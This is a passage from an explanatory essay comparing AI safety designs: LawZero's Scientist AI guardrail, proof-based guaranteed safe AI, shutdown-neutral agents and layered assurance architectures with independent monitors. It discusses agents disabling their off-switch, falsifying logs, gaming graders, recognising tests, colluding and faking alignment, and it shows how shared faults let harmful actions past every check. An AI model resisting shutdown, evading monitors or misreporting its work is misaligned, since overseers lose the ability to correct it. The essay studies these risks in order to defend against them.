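and a negative result counts as zero. The clinic's answer makes harm less likely, so the scaffold releases it. Now suppose an attacker asks whether a certain command would take over servers that lack the patch. If an answer would raise the probability of a serious break-in from 0.1% to 2%, the rise is about 3.0. With a threshold of 0.1, the scaffold withholds the answer and returns the symbol "noprediction".

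A similar check can block actions. If an AI agent proposes to install the patch, the Predictor estimates the harm and the scaffold can refuse. In their analysis, Bengio and colleagues assume that refusing is the cautious choice, and they say that cases where it carries its own risks need separate treatment. Security patches are such a case, because refusing to install one leaves the security flaw open.

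### Training that ignores consequences

An accurate predictor could still have a motive to interfere with the events it predicts. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to forecast the team's World Cup results. He can make sure his forecast is correct by predicting defeat and throwing the game.

Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove this motive by never rewarding or selecting a candidate model for what its deployed outputs cause in the world. Developers may penalise the Predictor for answering 5% when the evidence supports 15%, but they must not reward it, or choose one saved version over another, on the grounds that clinics using it lost fewer records.

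The ban covers good consequences as well as bad ones. If a version of the Predictor exaggerated every risk, it would frighten clinics into making backups, and they would lose fewer records. Developers who judged the Predictor by lost records would then rate that version highly. Repeatedly selecting versions this way would favour answers that led people to act as the developers wanted, whether or not the answers were true.

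The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Developers may also include what happened after deployment as ordinary records in the dataset for a later training run. A company that sells the system would find the rule hard to keep, though, because dropping versions that customers dislike means selecting for effects on customers.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition based on symmetry. For example, suppose a counter starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The Predictor's announced forecast can shift the chance of an upward move anywhere between a quarter and three-quarters. Nothing in the past distinguishes up from down, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must treat the two directions symmetrically. It cannot steer the counter to +5 from both above and below, because any pull toward +5 must come with an equal pull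 toward −5.

The definition has gaps, which its authors point out. A Predictor that steered the counter toward zero would pass, since zero is its own mirror image. The protection also weakens when the world has few such symmetries. And outsiders can't easily tell from a system's answers whether its training met the requirement, so they would have to inspect the training process.

### The bound on dangerous Predictors

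Training starts from random numbers and involves chance throughout, so the same procedure could produce many different Predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail would raise the risk of the specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. They then prove that, at every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

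Both terms depend on grouping all possible Predictors by their loss, which is the overall distance between their answers and the target. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the network's weights are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction of any group. If at most one in a billion Predictors in each group is dangerous before training, and training multiplies that fraction by at most a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

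The proof is short. After training, the dangerous fraction in each group is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all groups can't be higher. The theorem does not establish whether C_bad and R_shell are small, which is the important question.

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm needs many errors that fit together. Suppose an attacker can succeed only if the guardrail wrongly approves 40 separate steps. If one Predictor in ten makes each error, and the errors are independent, the dangerous fraction is

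0.1^40 = 10^(−40)

Even if training multiplied that by a million, the bound would be 10^(−34). Bengio and colleagues use a similar example with 10,000 errors that each have a probability of 1%, which gives 10^(−20,000).

C_bad should be small because training does not push toward the dangerous Predictors. Ordinary reinforcement learning can make a rare habit, such as opening the answer folder, more common, but consequence-invariant training rewards only agreement with the evidence.

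Neither number can be computed directly. R_shell is especially hard to measure by experiment, because it compares a well-trained Predictor with random networks that are equally accurate, and almost no random network is. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors from different random starts and searching those with similar losses for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute their view that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

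### When errors share a cause

The figure of 10^(−40) assumes that a Predictor's errors are independent, but they can share a cause, as failures of backup safeguards can. If the attacker's 40 steps install the same booby-trapped patch at 40 clinics, a Predictor that misjudges the patch once will misjudge it all 40 times, and the dangerous fraction is one in ten.

Less obvious shared causes have the same effect. Suppose one Predictor in a thousand trusts anything with a vendor's digital signature, and all 40 steps exploit this. The dangerous fraction is then at least 0.1%, whatever the other 999 do. The bound is 1% if training multiplies that fraction by ten, but 100%, which rules out nothing, if training multiplies it by a thousand.

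Neural networks are prone to this because they use the same weights to answer many questions. A network that has learned a bad rule about signatures will apply it wherever it seems to fit.

Bengio and colleagues don't assume independence in the theorem, and they state clearly that their 10,000-error calculation is only an illustration. An appendix replaces it with a more careful bound for each group:

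dangerous fraction ≤ exp(K + M + ln N − d × Ψ)

In simplified notation, K measures how far training happens to favour dangerous Predictors, M accounts for a skewed starting distribution, and N is the number of error patterns that could cause the harm. The number of independent ways a Predictor can be wrong, d, is enormous because it grows with the number of possible questions. Ψ measures how strongly the geometry of the group makes harmful patterns rare.

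If d is a million and Ψ is 0.001, the last term is −1,000, and the others would have to be almost that large to matter. If Ψ is a millionth, the last term is only −1 and the bound is almost uninformative. According to the paper, this can happen when harmful errors line up with changes to the network that hardly affect its loss. This is the signature problem in geometric terms, because a bad rule that matters only in rare attacks adds very little to the Predictor's training loss.

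As a partial remedy, their design requires training to give substantial weight to the questions the guardrail will face, so that errors on them are heavily penalized. This helps with hazards the designers think to include. For other hazards, only experiments on trained Predictors could begin to show whether shared errors are rare.

### Objections and replies

Training might produce a hidden optimiser, a process inside the network that pursues a goal not included in the training objective. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process could do serious harm only through a coordinated pattern of false answers to the guardrail, and that such patterns are rare at every level of loss and are not rewarded. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out. The argument about reward is good because it removes the best-understood route by which models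 acquire unwanted goals. I find the argument about rarity weaker, since a hidden optimiser is a shared cause that could produce 40 errors as easily as one.

The footballer's problem needs a different response. During training, the Predictor gets questions of the form "if the answer given were q, how likely would the event be?" It learns to predict the effects of any answer, but the real effects of its own answers are never used in training, so it isn't rewarded for making a prediction come true. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that ensuring the Predictor evaluates these hypothetical questions accurately "remains an open problem".

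The network might internally detect a back door in the patch but still rate the patch safe. Getting a model to report what it has detected is known as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues rely on the Predictor using the same language for hidden facts as for observed ones, so people can ask it about the back door directly. The Explainer's proposed facts also feed into the final probability, and training penalises any that do not fit with the rest, so an explanation that sounds good but doesn't support the answer should raise the loss. Bengio and colleagues concede that this is only a partial solution, because some of what a network has learned may never be expressed in words. Their bound is meant to cover this remaining danger, so the doubts about R_shell apply here too.

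Exact Bayesian inference is also infeasible, and the data are finite. Bengio and colleagues reply that approximation makes the Predictor less accurate but doesn't give it an incentive to influence the world. Designers can allow for error with cautious thresholds, and the system can abstain when it is very uncertain. Bengio and colleagues also show that confident answers unsupported by the evidence become vanishingly rare as computing power grows, provided that the Predictor converges on its target for the questions people ask.

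This result concerns typical questions. An attacker or a capable agent would look for unusual ones and might find one on which the Predictor is confident but wrong. The result also doesn't establish how much computing power is enough.

### What the argument does not cover

The safety argument covers only the danger of goals arising inside the Predictor, not the danger of people misusing an honest Predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version should accept only questions in factual form and none about how agents would behave. Otherwise, a user could ask what an expert chemist in the user's position would do to make an illegal drug.

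The theorem doesn't cover mistakes caused by missing evidence either, because it measures danger by the Bayesian posterior rather than by what would really happen. If a patch is malicious but the data contain no sign of it, a perfect Predictor will rate it safe, and this doesn't count as a failure under the theorem's definition. A research agent working on new chemicals or new AI systems would encounter many hazards with few precedents in the data.

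Even a perfect Predictor requires the further assumption that answers that are acceptable individually are also acceptable together. Suppose a disaster initially has a one-in-a-million probability, and each answer adds 0.01 to its log-odds. After 1,000 answers, the log-odds have risen by 10 and the probability is about 2%. Bengio and colleagues say designers would have to check this assumption for each use, perhaps by giving the system a total risk budget.

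People also have to define the harm. The authors say that a definition that could withstand determined optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but they argue that theirs needn't be perfect because it affects only the guardrail. That is reasonable for a Predictor that doesn't look for loopholes, but less so when the guardrail has to restrain an agent that is good at finding them.

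The argument also doesn't cover agents built on top of the Predictor or groups of Predictors that interact. The bound applies to a single Predictor, but two Predictors that forecast each other's answers could affect markets or elections in ways that neither would alone.

### What LawZero has built so far

The 2026 paper is theoretical and reports no trained Predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. The experimental paper on LawZero's research page tested ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and found that they could detect, often with perfect accuracy, when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. This could matter for safety testing, since a model might use such signs to tell whether it is in training, but it isn't evidence that Scientist AI works.

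Basic parts of the design are still research topics. MATS's *LawZero* page, which advertises supervised projects for newcomers to AI safety research, includes contextualisation and uncertainty estimation in its list of topics.

LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists and had about 40 staff in July 2026, according to Patriquin's (2026) *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA donated computing resources that month for training and evaluating the core components. On 16 September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, according to LawZero (2026).

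Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first would be a guardrail that checks the actions of other companies' models, such as Claude and Gemini. Catherine Saine, a vice-president at LawZero, told Patriquin that the organisation might eventually offer a complete alternative to those models, but it had not settled on a final product.

### Whether it could compete with agents

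In principle, Scientist AI keeps all of a language model's knowledge, because contextualisation only adds information about sources. Bengio and colleagues describe how the Predictor could still do ordinary next-word prediction, by estimating the probability of each possible next word as a statement about the text. They expect the same network designs, data and computing power to be enough, but have not tested this.

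The cost could still be a serious obstacle. The Predictor must train only on contextualised data, so LawZero can't adapt an existing model. It would have to process a huge body of text and then train from scratch. Averaging over the Explainer's proposals also adds to the cost of each answer. The proposal includes a cheaper experiment, fine-tuning an existing language model with the same method. That would not meet the data requirement, but it could show whether the method improves honesty and reasoning.

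Training is a greater handicap for work that involves action, because the Predictor may not learn from rewards for success as today's agents do. Bengio and colleagues propose letting an untrusted model suggest ideas or actions, with the Predictor serving as a guardrail that judges them within a wider system of checks. This system could do everything the untrusted model can do except the actions the guardrail blocks, so it could compete if the checks were fast and rarely refused harmless actions. But a guardrail with far less computing power than the model it checks would also face the limits that Ball and colleagues proved for filters.

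Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if two theories fit all the past data equally well, Scientist AI averages over both and has no drive to run an experiment that would decide between them. This is deliberate, but deciding what to test next is a large part of what a research agent does. The scaffold could do some of this work. For example, it could have the Predictor forecast the result of each possible experiment under both theories, then choose the experiment where the forecasts differ most. Somebody would still have to decide which disagreements are worth an expensive experiment, and nobody yet knows how to write that judgement down as an explicit rule.

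## Designs with proved guarantees and designs with layers of checks

Scientist AI needs a central model that nobody has trained yet. Two other families of design work with whatever model a developer already has and rely on the system around it for safety. In proof-based designs, the AI's output takes effect only after a computer has checked a proof that the output obeys a safety rule. Layered designs divide an AI system's powers among several parts, so a harmful action has to get past several checks.

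### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) grouped several proof-based proposals under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Bengio is one of its 17 authors. Like RESI, the paper argues that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed testing. Bridges were once unreliable too, and about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

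A guaranteed safe system has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

For example, a laboratory robot that heats flasks of solvent might have the specification that the liquid must never get hotter than 80 °C. In the world model, which uses invented numbers here, the heater warms the liquid by at most 2 °C per second, the liquid warms by at most another 3 °C after the heater goes off, and the thermometer is accurate to within 1 °C. A small controller reads the thermometer every second, turns the heater off at the first reading of 70 °C or more, and leaves it off.

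If a reading is below 70 °C, the liquid is below 71 °C, so a second later it is below 73 °C and the controller takes another reading. If that reading is 70 °C or more, the controller turns the heater off and the liquid stays below 76 °C. If the reading is lower, the liquid is again below 71 °C and the same argument applies. This proves that a flask that starts cool never reaches 80 °C.

The proof covers every possible series of readings, whereas a thousand test runs cover only a thousand of them. It also holds whichever AI model plans the robot's experiments, because it is about the controller. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that such a guarantee can hold even if nobody understands the AI inside the system.

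Guarantees can also be probabilistic. If the thermometer in the world model sticks in at most one run in ten million, the verifier can derive the same limit on how often the liquid overheats.

For a larger system, such a proof could be far too long for people to write. AI could write it, and a small, trusted program could check it.

### When the world model is wrong

The proof about the heater is correct, but the flask could still boil over because some reactions release their own heat. If a reaction warms the liquid by 40 °C after the heater goes off, the model's figure of 3 °C is wrong and the guarantee no longer holds.

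Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies to people who think the world is too complex to model. One is that the model can include uncertainty. If the designers allow for 12 °C of further warming instead of 3 °C, the highest safe cut-off falls from 74 °C to 65 °C. The robot is then safe with more reactions, but can no longer run any that need 70 °C. The model can also list everything a technician might do instead of predicting what they will do, and the verifier must then show that the rule holds in every case.

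Doubts about the whole model carry over into the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that provably obeys the rule in the model will obey it in reality over n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

If we count each run as a step and the model is wrong in one run out of 10,000, the chance of completing 1,000 runs without an error is about 90%. A sticking thermometer matters little compared with the remaining 10% chance that the model is wrong at least once.

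Even this may be too optimistic when a capable agent chooses the steps. An agent that searches for the highest-scoring plan the verifier will accept may find one that the model misjudges, because a plan looks better than it is when the model misses its dangers. Tomašev and colleagues' warning that agents exploit flaws in simulators applies here too. An error rate measured on ordinary plans could be far too low for the plans such an agent picks.

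Another reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because the AI's model might be spread over billions of weights that nobody can read. A harmful plan also needs accurate predictions only about its own steps, while a guarantee has to hold for everything the system might do.

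Their best reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. For example, a chemist who reads the assumption "at most another 3 °C" can object to it before anyone turns on the heater.

In *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, David Dalrymple adds that a world model should support a proof that, for example, the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. It is not a simulator and doesn't have to forecast the weather 15 years ahead. He thinks science already has the right theories at the scale of power grids and factories, though many thousands of scientists might have to audit the models with AI's help. The case is weaker for systems that deal mainly with people. The 2024 paper itself expresses doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable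 and highly accurate.

### When the rule leaves something out

The 80 °C limit is a stand-in for the real aim that nobody gets hurt. A robot could obey the limit and still fill the room with toxic gas at 60 °C.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is a vague concept. People disagree about borderline cases, and whether advice harms someone can depend on many facts about that person's life. Designers can use stand-ins that are easier to define, such as a limit on how dangerous an automated drug laboratory's molecules may be. They can also combine several specifications, or let a neural network recognise a concept such as "person" within an otherwise formal rule. Using a network this way lets rules cover more, but the guarantee then depends on whether the network recognises people correctly.

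The paper ranks specifications on a scale from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, where one specification captures everything that humans might want in every context. The heater rule would be at level 3, which covers handwritten rules about limited properties. Such rules are enough for many machines, but a superintelligence that gives advice on any subject would need more.

Dalrymple's most cautious suggestion is to put a superintelligence in a sealed container and ask it only questions that have a single correct answer. If asked to design a good heating schedule, the AI could choose one that serves a hidden purpose. Its operators would instead ask for the shortest schedule that stays below 76 °C, with rules for breaking ties, so that the AI could choose only whether to answer. This restriction rules out asking it to choose a research direction. Dalrymple estimates that tasks with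 a single correct answer generate 5–12% of GDP, far less than unrestricted AI could contribute.

### What the UK programme has shown

The largest test of these ideas is the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as its director. Its budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. This would help build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

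ARIA has since changed much of this plan. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency cancelled a funding round for specialised AI systems shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple had come to think that it would probably select no team, because general-purpose models were acquiring the same abilities. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, reports in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million for the specialised systems went to software tools for modelling and proof instead. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

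ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. This is a sensible place to start, because software is much easier to model than a chemical plant. In an earlier American defence programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter that carried people. The main obstacle was that the work of writing proofs grew too quickly as systems got larger, and AI may now be able to do most of that work. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in late 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He also expects AI to find a proof checker much harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

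So far, the programme has produced mostly theory. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists university teams working on mathematical languages for world models, specifications and proofs. When Dalrymple gave his interview, there were no world-modelling tools to try, but he expected useful ones by the end of 2027, when the programme finishes. The most practical project on ARIA's page concerns drug supply chains. Its team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models, and is now working with companies to test applications.

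Dalrymple still thinks the approach is technically feasible, but that it would come too late to prevent dangerous superintelligence. He now expects well-behaved AI systems to use the tools to prove things to one another and defend jointly against rogue ones. Unlike the original plan, this one needs many AI systems that are already trustworthy. Ammann's open questions also include how far the programme's tools depend on the alignment of the AI agents that use them.

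### Agents with no reason to stay on

Some safety properties are easier to state than "cause no harm". The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed one for agents that people may need to switch off. He would train an agent to have preferences only between courses of events of equal length, a condition he calls POST. The agent could prefer a good day's work to a bad one but would have no preference between running for one day and running for two. Thornley argues that, under some further conditions, such an agent will ignore how likely it is to be switched off when it decides what to do.

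Suppose a laboratory agent has a 50% chance of being switched off after one day. It will have analysed 10 samples by then, or 20 if it runs for two days. It could spend an hour disabling the switch, which would cost it one sample but raise its chance of a second day to 99%. Here is how an ordinary agent that wants to analyse as many samples as possible would compare the options:

| | If it runs one day | If it runs two days | Expected samples |
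|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Disable the switch | 9 | 19 | 18.9 |

The ordinary agent disables the switch. Thornley's agent ignores the last column and compares 10 with 9 and 20 with 19. It leaves the switch alone because that is better in both cases.

This works because disabling the switch takes effort or resources. If doing so also freed up memory and sped up the analysis, the agent would have a reason to do it. The design also doesn't prevent harm while the agent is running. And developers have to instil the property by training, so it may fail in situations that the training didn't cover. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* suggests keeping such methods ready in case resistance to shutdown becomes a major problem.

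### What impossibility proofs rule out

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, however they design it. He thinks the best they can hope for is "Safer AI", which he considers inadequate when human survival is at stake. He largely accepts the case against late fixes, agreeing that safe motives probably have to be built in at the design stage, but he doubts that early design can succeed.

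He argues that nobody has proved the control problem solvable, even in principle, and that computer scientists normally rule out impossibility before they invest in a problem. This is a fair criticism of overconfidence, but the lack of a proof does not show that the problem is unsolvable.

Some theorems in computer science limit what safety checks can do. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. It follows that no checker can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will overheat a flask. For any program P that has no access to the heater, we can write a second program that runs P and then turns the heater on full. The second program overheats the flask if and only if P stops. A perfect checker for overheating would therefore reveal whether P stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

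The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer about every program. The laboratory needs only one program that heats flasks and that someone can prove safe, and the small controller is one. A checker can also return "don't know", and the laboratory can refuse to run anything without a proof. It will then reject some safe programs, but as long as the world model is right, it will never run a program that breaks the rule.

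Yampolskiy himself says that people can verify and fully control a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe. He also quotes Yudkowsky's objection to claims that friendly AI is impossible: "It only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier." An argument that no safe design exists has to cover every design anyone could think of.

Yampolskiy, however, concentrates on what he regards as the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, which is far more complex than tic-tac-toe. Designers could require each new version to come with a safety proof that a fixed outside program checks, but the most capable versions may be impossible to prove safe. Nobody has yet produced the counterexample, a superintelligence design with such a proof.

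With today's models, the number of possible prompts is a bigger obstacle to a proof than Turing's theorem. A neural network that reads a prompt and predicts one token always finishes, so in principle you could test it on every prompt. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, so a proof would have to cover them without checking each one. The theorem about filters doesn't apply to every model, so it doesn't rule out a safe design either.

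RESI hopes its results will include impossibility results, which can show that a problem needs a different formulation. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to start it. They also want to study whether guarantees still hold when people combine systems. For example, one robot might provably never leave a flask on the heater for more than an hour, while another provably never leaves one on the bench. The first would move the flask to the bench, the second would put it back on the heater, and the flask would stay hot all night even though both proofs are correct. RESI's page reports no results yet, and the institute still has to choose the topics and leaders of its working groups.

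### Dividing an agent's powers

Lu and Bengio start from the assumption that any part of an AI system may fail. Their "assurance architecture" gives four jobs to separate parts:

- Planning: the scaffold works out a plan and proposes actions.
- Permission: the harness controls which tools, data and network connections the system can use.
- Prediction of harm: a supervisory model, such as Scientist AI's Predictor, estimates what an action would probably cause.
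- Verification: independent checks establish whether the action is authorised, whether its target is what the planner thinks it is, and whether conditions have changed.

People set the goals, the limits, the harms to avoid and the level of risk they will accept. Before any consequential action, the harness collects evidence from the other parts. It can then allow the action, allow it under extra controls, ask for a different plan, refer the decision to a person or switch to a safe fallback. In the gym case, checking who owned the first reservation would have stopped the agent.

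The design also includes a monitor that the agent cannot influence. It receives copies of the agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel, writes nothing to storage the agent can reach, and reports to people by a separate route. Lu and Bengio want this because a capable agent might notice that it was being watched and behave differently. Because the monitor has its own copy of the traffic, it also doesn't depend on records that an agent could falsify, as some of OpenAI's agents learned to do.

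Lu and Bengio have not tested the whole arrangement. It also depends on a harm predictor good enough to judge an agent's plans, and LawZero has not yet demonstrated one.

### Limits on a research agent

A research agent is harder to restrict than a booking assistant because changing software is its job. If the agent from the earlier example could improve spam filters by rewriting everything around the model, it could also rewrite its own permissions. The distinction between scaffold and harness therefore matters. The agent could be allowed to change the filter, its search strategy and how it remembers past attempts, but it should have no way to change the grader, the monitor, the logs or the code that grants permissions.

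A team independent of the agent should hold the grading data on a separate machine. The agent would submit a filter and receive a score without seeing the test mail. It would still learn a little about the test from each score, so over thousands of submissions it could gradually fit its filters to the test. The team could limit the number of submissions and keep some mail for a final test whose results never go back to the agent.

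Approval is harder to arrange because people's time is limited. If an agent proposes 500 experiments a day and 2% of them need approval, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each will need less than two hours. If 20% need approval, the reviews will take almost 17 hours, and people will start approving experiments without reading them. The rules should therefore let cheap, reversible experiments through automatically. People should decide on experiments that reach outside systems, use real customers' mail, operate laboratory equipment or train a model that will take over the agent's own job. The last category matters most for self-improvement because a mistake there could affect every later experiment.

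A design can combine proofs with layers of checks. A trained model that predicts harm is far too complicated to prove reliable at present, but the part that grants permissions can be a small piece of ordinary code. Engineers have already verified software of this kind. One example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which was among the components that withstood attack in the American programme.

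Some of these limits are already in use. In *AISAC*, Bhattacharya and Som (2025) describe a system of AI agents at Argonne National Laboratory that helps scientists with work on combustion, materials and the safety of energy processes. Its planning agents cannot use tools, because the software gives them no connection to any, whatever they write. Many other agent systems only instruct a planner not to act, and it may ignore the instruction.

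Planners hand each task to helper agents, which can use only the tools and document collections that people have assigned to them. By default, planners can nest at most two levels deep, so an agent can't create an endless chain of agents. Agents must state a reason for every tool call, and the system records each step before the next one begins. They can take actions with outside consequences, such as submitting a computing job or changing data, only through tools that a project has explicitly registered.

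AISAC restricts who can act more than it restricts the consequences of those actions. A planner that cannot submit jobs can still ask a helper with the right permission to submit a harmful one, and the helper may do it. The stated reasons are useful to a supervising scientist, but they can be misleading. AISAC is also less autonomous than the research agents in the argument for superintelligence, because scientists start each task and the agents cannot extend their own powers. Bhattacharya and Som have not yet published a full evaluation of AISAC.

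### When the checks fail together

Layers are extremely effective if their failures are unrelated. Suppose a research agent's harmful proposals must pass three checks, each of which misses 5% of them. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%

or about one in 8,000. Now suppose that 2% of harmful proposals share some feature that defeats all three checks. Each check may still miss only 5% in total, and so look just as good when people test it alone, but about 2% of harmful proposals now get through. That is one in 50, or 160 times as many.

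Improving the same checks wouldn't help much. If each missed 3% of harmful proposals instead of 5%, the 2% that they all miss would still get through. Adding a fourth check would help more, even if it missed 20% of all harmful proposals, as long as it didn't share the other checks' weakness. It would reduce the proportion that gets through to about 0.4%.

A research agent's checks could easily share a cause of failure. The planner, the harm predictor and the reviewer might all run on the same model, or on models that learned the same mistake from the same data. All three might also read a log that the agent can alter. If an AI company upgrades its agents by giving both the planning and the checking to a newly trained model, any fault in that model will affect both.

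*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* looks for shared causes among seven ways to make a model safe. It considers six conditions in which these might fail:

- AI capabilities advance very far or very suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely.
- Judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it.
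- Good behaviour in training fails to carry over to new situations.

A seventh condition is that developers are unwilling to spend money on the method or accept lower performance to use it. The table shows the study's ratings.

| Method | Of the six conditions, how many could defeat it | Is its cost a serious obstacle? |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of answers | 5 | No |
| AI ratings based on written principles | 6 | No |
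| A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | No |
| Two AI systems debate before a human judge | 5 | Unclear |
| Changing internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 | No |
| People split tasks into parts for weaker AIs, then train a stronger AI on the results | 1 | Yes |
| Scientist AI | 0, with 2 unclear | Yes |

The first three methods are the easiest to add to today's training, but they share nearly all their weaknesses, so a company that used all three would have much less protection than it might expect from three methods. Debate and changing a model's internal activity are a better pair because, according to the ratings, they fail together under only one of the six conditions, when good behaviour in training does not carry over.

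The authors call their analysis exploratory, and these ratings are their judgements, not experimental results. The study's text is less favourable to the last two methods than its ratings are. The authors write that very capable systems might defeat Scientist AI, and that AIs working on separate parts of a task might deceive people or collude. Counting conditions also doesn't show how likely each one is. Scientist AI's good rating assumes that training produces a predictor without goals, the claim most in need of testing.

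The study predicts that Scientist AI will be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies that fear falling behind will probably not choose it. The study suggests that publicly funded projects, which face less competitive pressure, could develop such methods instead. Canada and Germany have promised LawZero money, which will help to test that idea.

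## Testing as systems improve, slowing down or prohibiting superintelligence

Nobody has yet trained the Predictor that Scientist AI needs, and the UK's work on mathematical guarantees has produced mostly theory, but AI companies keep releasing more capable models. Most rival proposals for keeping these models safe call for better tests, slower progress, a ban on superintelligence, or a society that can withstand more damage, none of which requires a new design. Some of these proposals would help safe designs, while others could compete with them for money, time or permission to train.

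### Testing, and AI that does alignment research

OpenAI and Anthropic build a model, test it, correct the faults they find and apply the lessons to the next one. The best argument for this approach is that people learn more from a real system than from an imagined one. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently or deceive anyone. Studying alignment with them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra supports this view.

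Both companies also use AI to speed up their research, and OpenAI wants it to do much of the work on alignment. Pachocki argues that safety methods have usually come from general progress in AI. For example, companies could monitor a model's written reasoning only once they had models that reasoned in writing. He wants to direct automated research toward new methods of this kind and to build up safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) for more capable models.

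The search for safety also brings the danger closer. Pachocki's strongest reason for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence against other AI systems. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) calls this circular because it answers powerful AI with more powerful AI. Defenders who get a model first can use it to fix security flaws before attackers have anything similar, so the argument isn't quite circular, but the same reason for hurrying will apply to every later model. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement with aligned systems.

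Alignment research is also hard to check. A computer can measure how fast a kernel runs, but there is no quick test of whether a new training method will keep a much more capable model honest. If the agent that invents the method is misaligned, people may miss a fault in its work.

Tests also have a statistical limit. Suppose a model completes 10,000 test runs without a serious failure. Its true failure rate could still be 0.03%, because a model that fails that often would pass all 10,000 runs about 5% of the time (0.9997^10,000 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, it would fail about 300 times a day if users gave it a million daily tasks. That is tolerable if the failures are cancelled gym reservations, but even one failure is too many if nobody can undo it. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't recognise them, though Astra often seemed to recognise tests.

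Systems that meet architectural requirements still need to be tested. Bengio and colleagues need experiments on trained Predictors to find out whether dangerous ones are rare. Testing and architectural requirements conflict only when a company treats good test results as a reason not to change how it trains its models.

### Slower progress and common limits

Pachocki also wants AI companies to slow down. He wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety bars, or conditions a company must meet before continuing development. He wants the bars to be mandatory and enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

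Amodei published a three-step plan the same month. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this step. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where such agreements are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei does not propose halting training. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent the time on alignment.

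In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter calling for a way to slow AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 2026). The signatories warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools (Fortune, 2026).

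In November, Pachocki proposed one such tool, a common limit based on how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The usual measure is the loss, also called log-perplexity:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

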